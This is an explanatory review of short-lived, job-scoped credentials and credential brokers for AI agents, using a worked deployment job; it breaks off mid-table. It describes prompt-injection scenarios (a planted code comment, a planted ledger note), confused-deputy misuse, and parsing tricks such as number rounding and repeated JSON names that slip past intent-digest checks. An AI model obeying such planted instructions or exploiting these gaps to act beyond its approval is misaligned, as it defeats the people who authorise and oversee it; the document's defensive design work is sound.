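# Job-scoped, short-lived and policy-pinned credentials for AI agents

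## What an access token is and how an agent's token gets misused

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, by reading files, calling web services or changing records. To show a service that it may take an action, the agent usually presents an access token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof that whoever presents it may do certain things. Job-scoped, short-lived and policy-pinned credentials are access tokens with narrower limits than most. Each one names a single job, expires within minutes, and carries, or is stored with, a fingerprint of the policy under which people approved the job. The organisation that runs the agent can cancel the token at any moment, and the agent gets a new one only while the original approvals remain valid. Engineers disagree about whether these limits belong in the token, in a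 broker (a service that holds the real credentials and either acts for the agent or issues it narrow ones), or in the service that applies the action.

A job here is one piece of work with a stated goal, a start and an end. For example, a coding agent might be given job J-17, which is to publish release 2.4 of a web service to production, the live system that customers use. Ana, who owns the release, and Ben, from security, have approved the job under version 7 of the company's policy. The agent's tokens last 10 minutes.

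### Who issues a token and who checks it

Before tokens, an application needed a person's password to act on their behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that fetches a user's pictures from a photo site. With her password, the service could do everything she could. She could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it. OAuth 2.0, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has the application use a token instead. The user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a token for her photos.

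In J-17 the agent plays the same role as the printing service. It asks for permission and receives a grant, a record of the owner's consent. The agent then identifies itself to the issuer, the service that creates and signs tokens, and presents the grant. The issuer checks both and returns an access token. The agent sends this token with every request to the deployment service, which checks it before doing anything. The component that makes this check and allows or refuses the request is the enforcement point.

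Hardt leaves the format open. A token can be a meaningless reference that the service looks up, or it can hold the authorization itself together with a signature. Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specifies a widely used format of the self-contained sort: a header, a set of fields and a signature, each in encoded text, with periods between them. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, then settles which fields an access token in this format should have. The ones that matter most here are:

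- issuer (`iss`): the server that created the token
- subject (`sub`): the person for whom the agent acts or, where no person takes part, the client application itself
- audience (`aud`): the service or services meant to accept the token
- scope (`scope`): the permitted kinds of access, in terms that the issuer defines
- expiry (`exp`): the moment from which services must refuse the token
- identifier (`jti`): a serial number that no other token shares

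A service that receives such a token must confirm that it is an access token, that it comes from the expected issuer, that its audience field includes the service, that its signature is valid and that it has not expired. Bertocci makes the identifier compulsory, but none of these checks uses it, so a service can follow the profile fully and still accept the same token repeatedly until it expires. Jones tells software to ignore any field it does not understand, unless the application has its own rules, so adding a job number or a policy hash has no effect at a service that has no code to check it.

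### What a hash, a signature and a key guarantee

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one. Anyone who has the hash of policy version 7 can therefore check whether a file matches that text byte for byte. Jones notes that the same data can have different line endings on different platforms. A policy file resaved with different line endings would have a new hash even if its rules were unchanged. A hash doesn't show who wrote the text, since anyone can compute one.

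A signature shows who issued the token. The issuer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If an agent edits its own token to add an hour or widen the scope, the signature no longer verifies. But the signature does not hide the token's contents. It also does not identify who is presenting the token, so a copy verifies just as well as the original.

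Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard under the same main title, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving possession of a key, so a copied token works as well as the original. For this reason, they require a limited lifetime and recommend an hour or less. By contrast, the sample token that Bertocci prints is valid for about 245 days, going by its issue and expiry times, though the sample illustrates the format and isn't a recommended lifetime. J-17's token lasts only 10 minutes, so even small differences between clocks matter. Jones lets services allow a few minutes' leeway for clocks that disagree, and three minutes would extend the token's life by 30%.

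A key-bound token works only with proof that the presenter holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes one way to provide that proof. When the agent asks for a token, it sends the issuer its public key and a proof signed with the private key, and the issuer ties the token to that key pair. With every later request, the agent sends a new signed proof that covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a SHA-256 hash of the token. The service checks that the key in the proof matches the one tied to the token. A thief who has only the token cannot make the proof. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends key-bound tokens to issuers and services generally. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele,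 Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) is a working-group draft that extends that advice to newly discovered threats.

Key-binding has a limit that matters more for agents than for most software. Fett and colleagues, who have malicious browser scripts in mind, concede that an attacker who runs code inside the client can get it to produce valid proofs, and they see no likely defence at that level. An agent that has been persuaded to make a bad request is in much the same position, because it uses the right key and produces a valid proof for an action it shouldn't take.

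An agent sends its access token to services, but it may also hold a refresh token, which it sends only to the issuer to get new access tokens with the same or narrower scope. In Hardt's scheme, the agent can do this when its access token expires, without asking the owner for consent again. A 10-minute access token is therefore a weak limit if the agent also holds a refresh token that works for a month. For clients that cannot keep a secret, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the issuer either to bind the refresh token to a key or to rotate it, replacing it at each use so that the old copy stops working.

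### Why agents strain the older practice

Companies have long given software its own accounts, for example for a payroll system or a nightly batch job that runs for years. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock observes that these accounts often have broad scopes and long-lived keys that their owners rarely replace. A single agent run may last only minutes. If it uses such an account, the key still works after the run ends, and copies of it remain in memory, in logs and in the machine's settings. Silverlock also warns that an agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it away before controls tuned to human activity react. Cloudflare sells network controls of the kind he recommends, which is a reason to treat his remedy with care, but his point about key lifetimes does not depend on that remedy.

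Agents also read text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a file, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the source code of release 2.4 contains a comment instructing any agent that reads it to publish a different build as well. The agent and its token are genuine, but Ana and Ben never approved the request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a preprint review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of the model. They point out that an e-mail inbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. They separate authentication, which establishes who is calling (and which the misled agent easily passes), from authorization, which determines whether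 that caller may take a particular action.

Some misuse happens without an attacker. When a reply fails to arrive, the agent cannot tell whether its action took effect. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their preprint survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a retry may then repeat the action. The agent may also delegate, or pass part of its authority to another agent or tool, which can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan. Each hand-over makes it harder to tell whose permission is in use. Silverlock judges that existing standards handle a single hand-over better than a long chain or a request with several people behind it.

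### The seven failure modes

The simplest misuse is theft. Somebody finds a copy of J-17's token in a log and uses it from another machine. If it is a bearer token, the thief can do whatever the agent could until the token expires. Even if the token lasts only ten minutes, a script can use it to publish something to production within seconds.

Replay means presenting the same token again when it should no longer be accepted. Jones and Hardt describe an attacker who reuses a token that a service has already seen. The agent can also replay a token by resending the request to publish release 2.4 because the first reply was lost. Ordinary access tokens are meant for repeated use, so reuse is a fault only where the approval was for a single action.

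In semantic replay, an agent uses an approval more times than allowed, obtaining a new token for each attempt. Each token has a new identifier and a valid signature. If Ana and Ben approved one publication and the agent publishes twice, a service that only checks for reused identifiers will accept both tokens. A retry after a timeout can cause this.

Lateral use means using a credential issued for one job or service to reach another. Jones and Hardt use the term "token redirect" for cases where a service accepts a token that the issuer meant for a different service. The audience field exists to prevent this, but it does not prevent lateral use between two jobs at the same service. An agent that used J-17's token to publish another product through the same deployment service would pass the audience check.

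A confused deputy is a component that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. Whoever planted the comment in the source code cannot publish to production, so they use the comment to get the coding agent to do it. Binding the token to a key does not prevent this, because the token is not stolen and the agent holds the key. Surapani and colleagues trace the problem to a division of roles. The user who asked for the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate, and only the credential is visible to the service.

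An agent's authority can also last longer than its job. If the agent publishes release 2.4 in the third minute and stops, its access token remains valid for seven more minutes, and a refresh token or account key remains valid for far longer. Another problem is that someone may withdraw approval for work already under way, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of a message waiting in a queue.

Finally, a policy can change before a token expires. Suppose the company adopts version 8 of its policy four minutes after the agent receives its token, and version 8 requires a test that release 2.4 has not had. For the next six minutes, the agent holds an unexpired token with a valid signature for an action that the company no longer permits. None of the fields that Bertocci requires records which policy the approval was based on.

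Each failure mode has a control meant for it, but the enforcement point needs certain facts to apply that control. The issuer can write some of these facts, such as the audience, into the token, but others change after the token is signed.

| Failure mode | Control meant for it | What the enforcement point has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a copied token | Key-bound token; short lifetime | The public key to which the issuer tied the token |
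| Replay | Single-use identifier | Which identifiers services have already accepted |
| Semantic replay | A count of uses kept against the approval, whatever the token | How often anyone has already acted on that approval |
| Lateral use | Audience and job fields | Its own name, and the job to which the request belongs |
| Confused deputy | A check of the exact action against the approved job | What the approvers agreed to, and for whom the agent is acting |
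| Authority outliving the job | Expiry; revocation when the job ends; renewal only while the approvals stand | Whether the job is still open and its approvals still hold |
| Policy changing under a live token | Policy hash or version, recorded at approval | Which policy is in force now, and whether a change should stop the job |

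## The case for writing the job's limits into the token

Suppose the coding agent works under an account that can publish any of the company's products to any environment. Ana and Ben approved only one publication, but whoever planted the comment in the source code can use the agent to do anything the account allows. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) bases its argument for narrow tokens on this mismatch. An agent with a role always holds all of that role's authority, so an attacker who takes over the agent's planning holds it too. Coetzee would instead give the agent authority only through a token that the issuer makes for one declared action on one resource and that expires within seconds.

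The case for writing the job's limits into the token is strong because the protection does not depend on the model resisting manipulation. Better training may make the agent fall for fewer planted comments, but nobody can say in advance which ones will still work. If the agent's only token permits nothing but publishing release 2.4 to production, the service will refuse any other request, even if a planted comment led the agent to make it. The service can also check such a token using keys it has already stored, without calling the issuer.

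Narrow tokens also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thief who uses a stolen access token to start a new transaction for a larger amount. A token that fixes the amount can't be used this way.

### The proposals and their status

Four Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the IETF, take this view, but they differ in what they put into the token and in who compares it with the request. SPT-Txn, proposed by Coetzee of Violet Sky Security, goes furthest. It has a root token, which sets the most an agent may do, and a leaf token for each transaction. If the agent delegates part of its authority to another agent, a delegated token between the root and leaf tokens carries the same limits or tighter ones. The leaf token carries a hash of the exact action, and Coetzee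 specifies how the enforcement point must compare that hash with the request.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) deals instead with what happens after a request enters a company's systems and passes through a dozen internal services. The service at the edge swaps the caller's access token for a transaction token, which travels with the request from then on. The transaction token records who the transaction is for, its purpose and details that must not change on the way. The paper's sample token covers the purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. Services must not use a transaction token as an OAuth access token, because an access token grants authority to a client, while a transaction token only records the context of one transaction.

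Each service must check the transaction token's signature, audience and expiry. The specification doesn't cover how the service then decides whether the recorded details permit the request. So a transaction token can record J-17's target precisely, but this has no effect at a service whose programmers never wrote code to compare the request with that target. The audience is also broad, because it is the whole trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules. During the working group's last call in spring 2026, a reviewer who signs as Dmitry (2026) listed narrowing the tokens to particular target services among the open issues. The July revision still uses the whole domain as the audience.

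*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds information about the agents involved to a transaction token. One field identifies the agent that obtained the original access token for the user. Another lists the agent now acting, the agent that began the chain and the number of agents so far. The service that issues the tokens must not rely on an agent's own report for anything that affects authorization. A service can use these fields to see which agents took part, but the underlying transaction token sets the limits on the action. Companies may add their own fields, such as a job number.

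Kasselman and Lombardo's group, which includes engineers from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, explains how to apply existing standards to agents and proposes no new token. They recommend transaction tokens for calls between internal services. In their June revision, they also define an agent's mission as the task or objective it receives from a user, a system or another agent. J-17's mission is to publish release 2.4 to production. A mission usually comes in ordinary language, and someone or something has to translate it into permissions before the agent asks for access. They leave that translation outside their specification.

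| Proposal | What it would fix in the token | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| SPT-Txn (Coetzee) | One action: its tool, parameters and target | Individual draft, revision 03 of 19 July 2026, intended as Experimental; expires 20 January 2027 |
| Transaction Tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | The person, purpose and details of one transaction inside a trust domain | OAuth working-group draft, revision 11 of 30 July 2026; the group has reached consensus and plans to send it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
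| Extension for agents (Raut) | The same, with the agents in the chain | Individual draft, revision 02 of 22 May 2026; expires 23 November 2026 |
| Agent authorization (Kasselman and colleagues) | Nothing new; it applies existing standards | Revision 03 of 6 July 2026; the IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it and has replaced it with a draft of its own |

None of the four is a finished standard. Transaction Tokens is the closest, and the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) records an implementation of an earlier revision with a live public demonstration. SPT-Txn has one author and has changed quickly. The March version of *Sovereign Policy Token Transactions (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) presented the design as an extension of Transaction Tokens but mistakenly cited the OAuth security guidance by Lodderstedt and colleagues as the source for them. The July revision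 corrects the citation and no longer depends on Transaction Tokens. Coetzee mentions a public reference implementation and a hostile security review of it, but gives no measurements of speed or of attacks stopped, so SPT-Txn's mechanism has to be judged on its reasoning, step by step.

### How the issuer makes a token

Coetzee wants issuers to give tokens only to software that can prove its identity, never to whoever holds a shared secret. The platform that runs the agent provides the proof. For instance, a cloud provider or SPIFFE, a widely used framework for giving programs verifiable identities, can sign a short statement that identifies the running program. The agent's runtime sends this statement to the issuer in a token exchange, a standard OAuth request that trades one token for another.

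The issuer verifies the statement with the platform's keys and disregards what the agent claims about itself. It accepts only signature algorithms on an approved list and rejects any statement without an expiry time. If the statement comes from SPIFFE or a cloud provider, it must also name this issuer's exchange address as its audience, which stops an attacker from reusing a statement made for another service. The issuer then puts the verified identity, the method of proof and a hash of the statement into the token. It must not log the statement itself or pass it on.

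Knowing which program is asking does not settle what the program may do. The issuer grants only the overlap between what the agent requests and what the policy permits:

granted scope = requested scope ∩ permitted scope

Suppose the coding agent requests permission to publish the web service to production and to the public beta site, and to delete old releases. Version 7 of the policy lets this agent publish the web service to production, beta and an internal staging site. The issuer grants only production and beta, because the policy does not permit deletion and the agent did not request staging. In Coetzee's words, a requested scope is "a ceiling, never an instruction". If the issuer granted whatever an identified program requested, even the least trusted program in the company could obtain any authority. The issuer also limits how many times the agent may pass its authority on.

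A token must expire no later than the platform's statement it relies on, because the platform vouches for the program only until then. After that, nobody has confirmed that the same program is still running. If the statement has six minutes left and the agent has not asked for a particular lifetime, the issuer may shorten its usual ten minutes to six. If the agent explicitly asks for ten, the issuer must refuse.

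Tulshibagwale and colleagues are more lenient on this point. Their issuing service must reject an expired token, but it may issue a transaction token that outlasts the token presented for it. It may also accept an unsigned description of the person the transaction is for, as long as the internal service making the request authenticates itself. That suits internal services that start scheduled jobs with no user present. It also means that a compromised internal service allowed to request transaction tokens could name a person who never asked for anything, unless the issuing service's rules prevented it.

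### The checks at the enforcement point

When the agent presents its tokens, the enforcement point runs eight checks. Each must fail closed, meaning that the enforcement point refuses the request if it cannot complete the check.

1. Signature: the enforcement point verifies every token with the issuer's registered key. It takes the algorithm from its own registry and not from the token's header, so an attacker cannot choose a weaker one.
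2. Time: it refuses any token outside its issue and expiry times, with a small allowance for clocks that disagree.
3. Audience: the leaf token must name this service.
4. Revocation status: if a token refers to a status list, the enforcement point looks up its entry in a stored copy of the list.
5. Key possession: the presenter proves that it holds the private key for the public key in the token, for example with DPoP.
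6. Chain: the enforcement point verifies every token from the root down. Each token contains a hash of the exact bytes of the one above it, so nobody can attach a genuine token to a different parent.
7. Scope: the request must fit within the limits of every token in the chain.
8. Transaction context: the leaf token's hashes must match the actual transaction and the actual request.

Services already check key-bound access tokens for signature, time, audience and possession. The misled agent in J-17 passes all four checks, but a check on transaction context would stop it.

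If the enforcement point keeps evidence of its decisions, it must sign a receipt for each one, including refusals. The receipt shows whether a check failed or a system the enforcement point depends on was unavailable, because an attack and an outage call for different responses. Coetzee also puts a hash of the applied policy in the receipt rather than in the token.

### The intent digest

The last of the eight checks depends on a fingerprint of the declared action, which Coetzee calls the intent digest. The action has three parts: the tool that the agent will call, the parameters it will pass and the target on which the tool will act. For J-17 they look like this:

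```
{"params":{"release":"2.4"},"target":"web/production","tool":"publish"}
```

The order of the parts and the absence of spaces matter. JSON, the text format in which programs commonly exchange such data, allows many spellings of the same content. One program may write the tool first and another the target, and either may add spaces or line breaks. Each spelling has a different hash, so Coetzee has both sides convert the action to a canonical form, a single agreed spelling, before they hash it. The rules come from an existing specification, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the names and removes optional spaces. The digest is then

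intent digest = base64url( SHA-256( "spt-txn-intent-v1" ‖ 0x00 ‖ JCS(action) ) )

The sign ‖ means that the pieces of data are joined end to end. The version label comes first, so that nobody can pass off a hash made for another purpose, such as a receipt, as an intent digest. A zero byte marks where the label ends. Base64url turns the 256-bit result into 43 ordinary characters that fit into a token. The issuer puts the digest into the leaf token and signs it. When the request arrives, the enforcement point builds the same three parts from the actual call, computes the digest again and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, it must refuse the request. It must also refuse a token with no digest, since an attacker could otherwise use such a token to avoid the check.

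All this works only if every program reads and writes the request in the same way. If the issuer and the enforcement point write the same action differently, their digests differ and Ana's approved release does not go out. A more dangerous failure occurs when two different actions are written the same way. Many programs store JSON numbers in a format that can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. They read the next whole number, which ends in 993, as that same number. Suppose the company identifies builds by number, Ana and Ben approve the build ending in 992, and the misled agent asks for the one ending in 993. An enforcement point that rounds the number computes the digest of the approved build and accepts the request. A deployment service that keeps every digit then publishes the other build. The token has failed to restrict the agent to the approved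 build, even though its signature is genuine and nobody has broken SHA-256.

A repeated name has a similar effect. If a request contains two targets, first `web/production` and then `web/beta`, some programs keep the first and others keep the last. The enforcement point could check production while the deployment service publishes to beta.

Coetzee handles these cases by rejecting unusual input instead of repairing it. Names must not repeat. Numbers must be whole and between −(2^53 − 1) and 2^53 − 1, which is why the release number 2.4 appears above as text in quotation marks. Text must be valid and may not contain the replacement character that programs substitute for unreadable bytes, because two different damaged names could otherwise become identical. The issuer and the enforcement point must share a single implementation of the canonical form. Developers must check its results against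 an independent implementation and test it with large amounts of malformed input.

Coetzee ranks a mismatch as the most likely risk and calls it a full authorization bypass, but gives no data for the ranking. The requirement to share one implementation is easy to meet when one company runs both sides, but much harder when the deployment service is another company's product, written in another programming language and updated on its own schedule. Even a shared implementation does not help if the service checks one reading of the request and then parses the original text again before acting. The service would have to act on the same parsed data that the enforcement point hashed.

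### The J-17 token, field by field

The token below is the leaf token for J-17 in SPT-Txn's format. The job identifier and policy hash fields are not part of SPT-Txn and appear here for illustration.

| Field | Value for J-17 | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's token issuer | SPT-Txn |
| `sub` | The coding agent | SPT-Txn |
| `iat` | 10:00:00 | SPT-Txn |
| `exp` | 10:10:00 | SPT-Txn |
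| `jti` | A serial number that no other token shares | SPT-Txn |
| `txn_token_type` | `TXN`, the code for a leaf token | SPT-Txn |
| `human_anchor` | A coded value that stands for Ana without revealing her name | SPT-Txn |
| `holder_key` | The agent's public key | SPT-Txn |
| `aud` | The deployment service | SPT-Txn |
| Transaction-context hash | A hash that ties the token to this one transaction | SPT-Txn, which does not name the field |
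| `spt_intent_digest` | The 43-character digest of the action shown above | SPT-Txn |
| `status` | Entry 1204 in the company's status list | SPT-Txn, optional |
| `job_id` | `J-17` | Added for illustration |
| `policy_hash` | The SHA-256 hash of policy version 7 | Added for illustration |

The example's leaf token lasts ten minutes, but Coetzee recommends seconds. The token also has only one `human_anchor`, which stands for the person who authorized the root token, so that field has no place for Ben's approval. The deployment service could use the job identifier to find a record that holds both approvals. But none of the eight checks covers either added field, so neither has any effect unless the company adds code for it.

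Now suppose the planted comment persuades the agent to publish release 2.4 to the public beta site, which neither Ana nor Ben approved. The agent sends its genuine token with a request whose canonical form is:

```
{"params":{"release":"2.4"},"target":"web/beta","tool":"publish"}
```

The signature is valid and the token is four minutes old. The audience is correct because production and beta are both behind the deployment service. The company has not revoked the token, the agent proves possession of its key, and the chain leads back to the root. The scope check also passes because the root token lets this agent publish to beta. The enforcement point then computes the digest of the actual request. That digest does not match the approved action's because one value differs, so the deployment service refuses to publish and the receipt records a violation.

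The same request would succeed with an ordinary access token that has a scope such as "publish". It would also succeed with a transaction token, unless the deployment service made its own comparison.

### What the token cannot settle

In this example, the agent read the comment after it already had a token for the right action, so its attempt to do something else was refused. If it reads the comment before it asks for a leaf token, it can declare beta as its target from the start. The policy permits this agent to publish to beta, so the issuer may well sign a digest for exactly that action, and all eight checks will then pass. The digest guarantees that the action matches the declaration, but Coetzee relies on the policy to determine whether the declaration is wise.

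To close this gap, the issuer would have to compare the declared action with what Ana and Ben approved. Someone would first have to express their approval in terms as exact as the tool, parameters and target. Kasselman and colleagues leave this translation open when they define the mission, but they do say that clicking "approve" in the agent's own interface is not an authorization until the issuer has turned it into a grant that others can verify. Under a related draft before the IETF's OAuth group, the deployment service would describe the operation in a challenge, and the issuer would obtain any approval needed for it before issuing a transaction token. Ana would then at least see the word "beta" before anything was published.

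A job also usually involves more than one action. Before it publishes anything, the coding agent reads files, runs tests and may find it needs a tool nobody expected. With SPT-Txn, it needs a new leaf token for each step. Having people approve every declaration makes J-17 slow. If the policy approves them automatically, the agent is again limited in practice by the policy, which is wider than the job.

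Coetzee concedes that SPT-Txn does not defend against an attacker who controls the issuer's signing key, or against an agent that carries out a harmful action it has permission for. In J-17, the digest covers the label "2.4" but not the software itself. If someone replaces the build after the approval and keeps the label, the agent will publish the replacement with a valid token. The company can prevent that by adding a hash of the build to the parameters. But if the build that Ana and Ben approved already contained harmful code, the hash will match and the agent will publish that code to production with a valid token.

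## The case for keeping the credential away from the agent

A token that names the job limits the agent only at services that read the job details. Many services accept only an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it until someone replaces it. If J-17's deployment service is one of them, SPT-Txn's intent digest has no effect there. The company can either give the key to the agent or have a broker keep it and use it on the agent's behalf.

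The broker's great advantage is that the agent never holds the API key, so it cannot leak it. A planted comment might cause a model to print its machine's settings, copy a secret into a log or send one to a stranger's server, but none of this exposes the key if the agent cannot reach it. The gateway project agentgateway (2026), which has an interest in promoting this approach, distinguishes between precautions that reduce the damage from a leak and brokering, which removes the credential from the agent altogether. The project also concedes that brokering is much easier to describe than to build.

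### Hartman's broker

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes such a broker in detail. It is an individual Internet-Draft from March 2026 that expires on 30 September and reports no measurements. The design splits the broker into a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request but never touches credentials, and a credential delivery point, which handles credentials but makes no policy decisions. The split is meant to prevent an attacker who breaks into one part from thereby controlling the other.

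A request goes through nine steps:

1. The agent fills in a task request envelope, a signed form that states the service, action, resource, lifetime and reason.
2. It sends the envelope to the decision point over a connection on which both sides prove their identity.
3. The decision point compares the request with the policy and with the agent's usual behaviour, and either decides at once or asks a person.
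4. If the answer is yes, it signs a decision that fixes the scope and lifetime and sends it to the delivery point.
5. The delivery point fetches the real credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token, and erases its own copy.
6. It gives the token to the agent.
7. The agent uses the token directly at the service.
8. The token expires. The agent cannot renew it and must prove its identity again to get another.
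9. A log that neither component can alter records the whole chain.

The decision point must ignore the reason the agent gives, so a misled agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive one. However, Hartman's form puts the job's identifier under the same heading as the reason. His list of the factors in the decision includes the agent's identity, the requested action, past behaviour and the level of approval required, but not the job. The log would tie a token to J-17, but the decision point would treat the same request the same way if it came from any other job.

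Hartman offers three models for what happens to the credential itself:

| Model | What the agent holds | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxy gateway | Only a token for the broker | Works with any service; the broker can inspect every request and reply | Two network hops per call; the proxy must understand every service's format |
| B: token minting | A real token, for seconds or minutes | The agent calls the service directly | The service must support short-lived tokens, and determines how narrow they can be |
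| C: credential wrapping | The real long-lived key, until the broker has it revoked | Works with any service | If revocation fails, the key stays live indefinitely |

Hartman recommends token minting, which gives the agent a working credential. He uses DPoP to bind the token to a key, but the agent generates that key, so an attacker who copies both from its memory can use the token elsewhere. Only the proxy gateway keeps the credential entirely away from the agent, as the case for brokers promises, and Hartman reserves it for services that do not support short-lived tokens or DPoP. Sweeney, in a draft due to expire in January 2027, also wraps credentials so that agents never see the underlying OAuth tokens.

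A broker is also useless if the agent can bypass it. Hartman therefore wants firewalls to block direct connections from agents to brokered services. This conflicts with token minting, where the agent has to connect directly, unless something on the network path, such as the traffic filter he suggests, lets through only requests that carry a token from the broker.

### The Sovereign Execution Broker

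The preprint *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the idea to changes in cloud systems and ties each use of a credential to one approved change. A separate admission service examines the change that an agent proposes. If the service approves the change, it signs a certificate that states the operation, target and parameters, the state of the system at the time, the policy version, a validity period and a one-time number.

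When the agent asks for the change, the broker first verifies the certificate's signature and dates and compares the request with the approved operation. The policy version must still be the current one, and nobody may have revoked the certificate. The broker then queries the live system to see whether it has drifted since approval:

distance( relevant state at approval, relevant state now ) ≤ ε

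The policy sets the tolerance ε. When ε is zero, any change to the relevant state blocks the request. In a simulated workload, this blocked 4.2% of requests.

Next, the broker reserves the one-time number by writing it and the certificate's identifier to a database table that rejects duplicates. The broker obtains a cloud identity only after reserving the number, so if two copies of a request arrive together, only one can reserve the number and the other never gets a credential. If the broker crashes after the reservation, the number can't be reused unless the broker can establish that the change never happened.

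The cloud identity is as narrow as the platform allows. In He and Yu's example of opening a firewall port, Amazon Web Services (AWS) can limit the identity to adding rules to one firewall group, but may not be able to limit it to port 443. So the broker's proxy checks the port before forwarding the request. If neither the platform nor the proxy can enforce some part of the approval, the broker refuses the request before obtaining any credential.

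He and Yu also sketch a proof that an agent cannot change production without a valid certificate. The proof assumes that the agent has no other credential that can change production, that the platform rejects everyone except the broker and the identities it creates, and that nobody has compromised the broker. In their tests, the prototype stopped every invalid request across nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each. These results show that the code enforces its rules, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop a live agent looking for a way around it, because He and Yu injected the cases themselves and simulated the network failures.

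### How short a cloud credential can be

Hartman's sample request is for a 60-second token, but cloud platforms set their own minimums. He and Yu ask AWS for the shortest session it offers, 900 seconds. AWS's *durationSeconds* reference page for developers confirms that minimum. Administrators can set the maximum between 1 and 12 hours for each role, which is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. AWS also lets the requester attach a session policy, which can narrow the role's permissions but never add to them.

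If J-17 used an AWS session, the credential would outlast the job's ten-minute limit by at least five minutes. If the agent held the credential, someone who stole it could use it during that extra time. A broker that holds the credential can stop using it when the ten minutes are up. This is a good reason to prefer a proxy to token minting on AWS, even though AWS supports both.

He and Yu report tokens that last 60 seconds in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines. Kubernetes' official documentation page *Projected Volumes* gives a default of one hour and a minimum of ten minutes. The same minimum appears in Kubernetes' *validation* (2025), which documents the code that checks requests to TokenRequest, the interface He and Yu describe using. That page covers version 1.34.1 and their cluster ran version 1.28, so the minimum could have been different, but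 they don't explain how they obtained a shorter token. Ten minutes is the safer figure to plan with. It suits J-17 but would be long for a job that takes seconds.

### Brokers in build pipelines and at Cloudflare

Credential brokers predate AI agents. A build pipeline, an automated sequence that tests and publishes software much as J-17 does, also runs programs that need credentials for a few minutes at a time. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (Avirneni, 2025) proposes three patterns for supplying them, and a company can combine all three. In "broker-in-the-middle", a small broker runs beside each job and fetches its credentials. "Policy-gated access" adds a policy engine, which can check whether the job may reach production and whether anyone has recorded an approval. With "just-in-time tokenization", the broker issues, for the approved purpose, a credential that lasts only minutes.

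Avirneni also describes the common bad habit of approving access in a chat message that has no connection to the system granting it. If Ana types "go ahead" in a chat when the pipeline already has the key, her message has no effect on its access. A policy-gated broker would withhold the credential until it found a record of her approval. Like Hartman, Avirneni offers a design but no measurements.

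Silverlock, in Cloudflare's access model, draws the boundary inside the agent, between the AI model and the harness, which is the program that carries out the model's tool calls. An identity broker issues a credential for one task, and the harness holds the key needed to use it. The AI model never receives that key and can act only through the harness.

Before the task starts, an access engine fixes the most it may do:

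task ceiling = approved task template ∩ authority of the person and the agent service ∩ policies of the company and the resource's owner

For every action, the harness freezes the complete request, has the access engine check it, and executes exactly that request. DPoP alone would not be enough, because its proof covers the request's address but not its body, which might contain the release number. At each renewal of the credential, the engine checks the original ceiling again and cannot extend the task's maximum lifetime.

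The ceiling can also shrink during the task, through a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. His example is a finance agent that fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. At the start, the agent is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. The policy marks the report as protected, so the harness holds it back until the routes to the processor and its support desk have closed. The agent then reads a planted note in a ledger, with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness refuses the request, and the network independently blocks a direct connection. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through an overly permissive output format.

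### J-17 through a broker

In this example, the deployment service accepts only its API key, and the company uses Hartman's proxy gateway. At 10:00 the agent submits an envelope asking to publish release 2.4 to production within the next ten minutes. Version 7 of the policy allows this with human approval, which Ana and Ben give. The decision point signs a decision for `web/production`, and the delivery point gives the agent a token that works only at the broker. The agent sends its publish request to the broker, which checks the token, adds the API key and forwards the request. The agent receives the service's reply but never the key.

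At 10:04 the agent reads the planted comment and requests to publish to beta. The broker compares the target with the signed decision and rejects the request. The agent can't bypass the broker by calling the deployment service directly, because it has no key and the firewall blocks the connection. If Ana cancels the job at 10:05, the broker stops forwarding the job's requests, and nobody has to change the API key.

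The refusal at 10:04 depends on how precisely the company configured the broker. Hartman lets administrators choose the level of detail, from read and write access to a whole service down to a single resource. If the decision specified only "publish", the broker would add the key and send the release to beta.

### What can go wrong with a broker

Hartman's abstract counts ten threats, but his appendix lists eleven:

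| Threat | Main defence | What remains, in Hartman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over the delivery point | Hardened system; erase credentials after use | The credential is briefly in memory |
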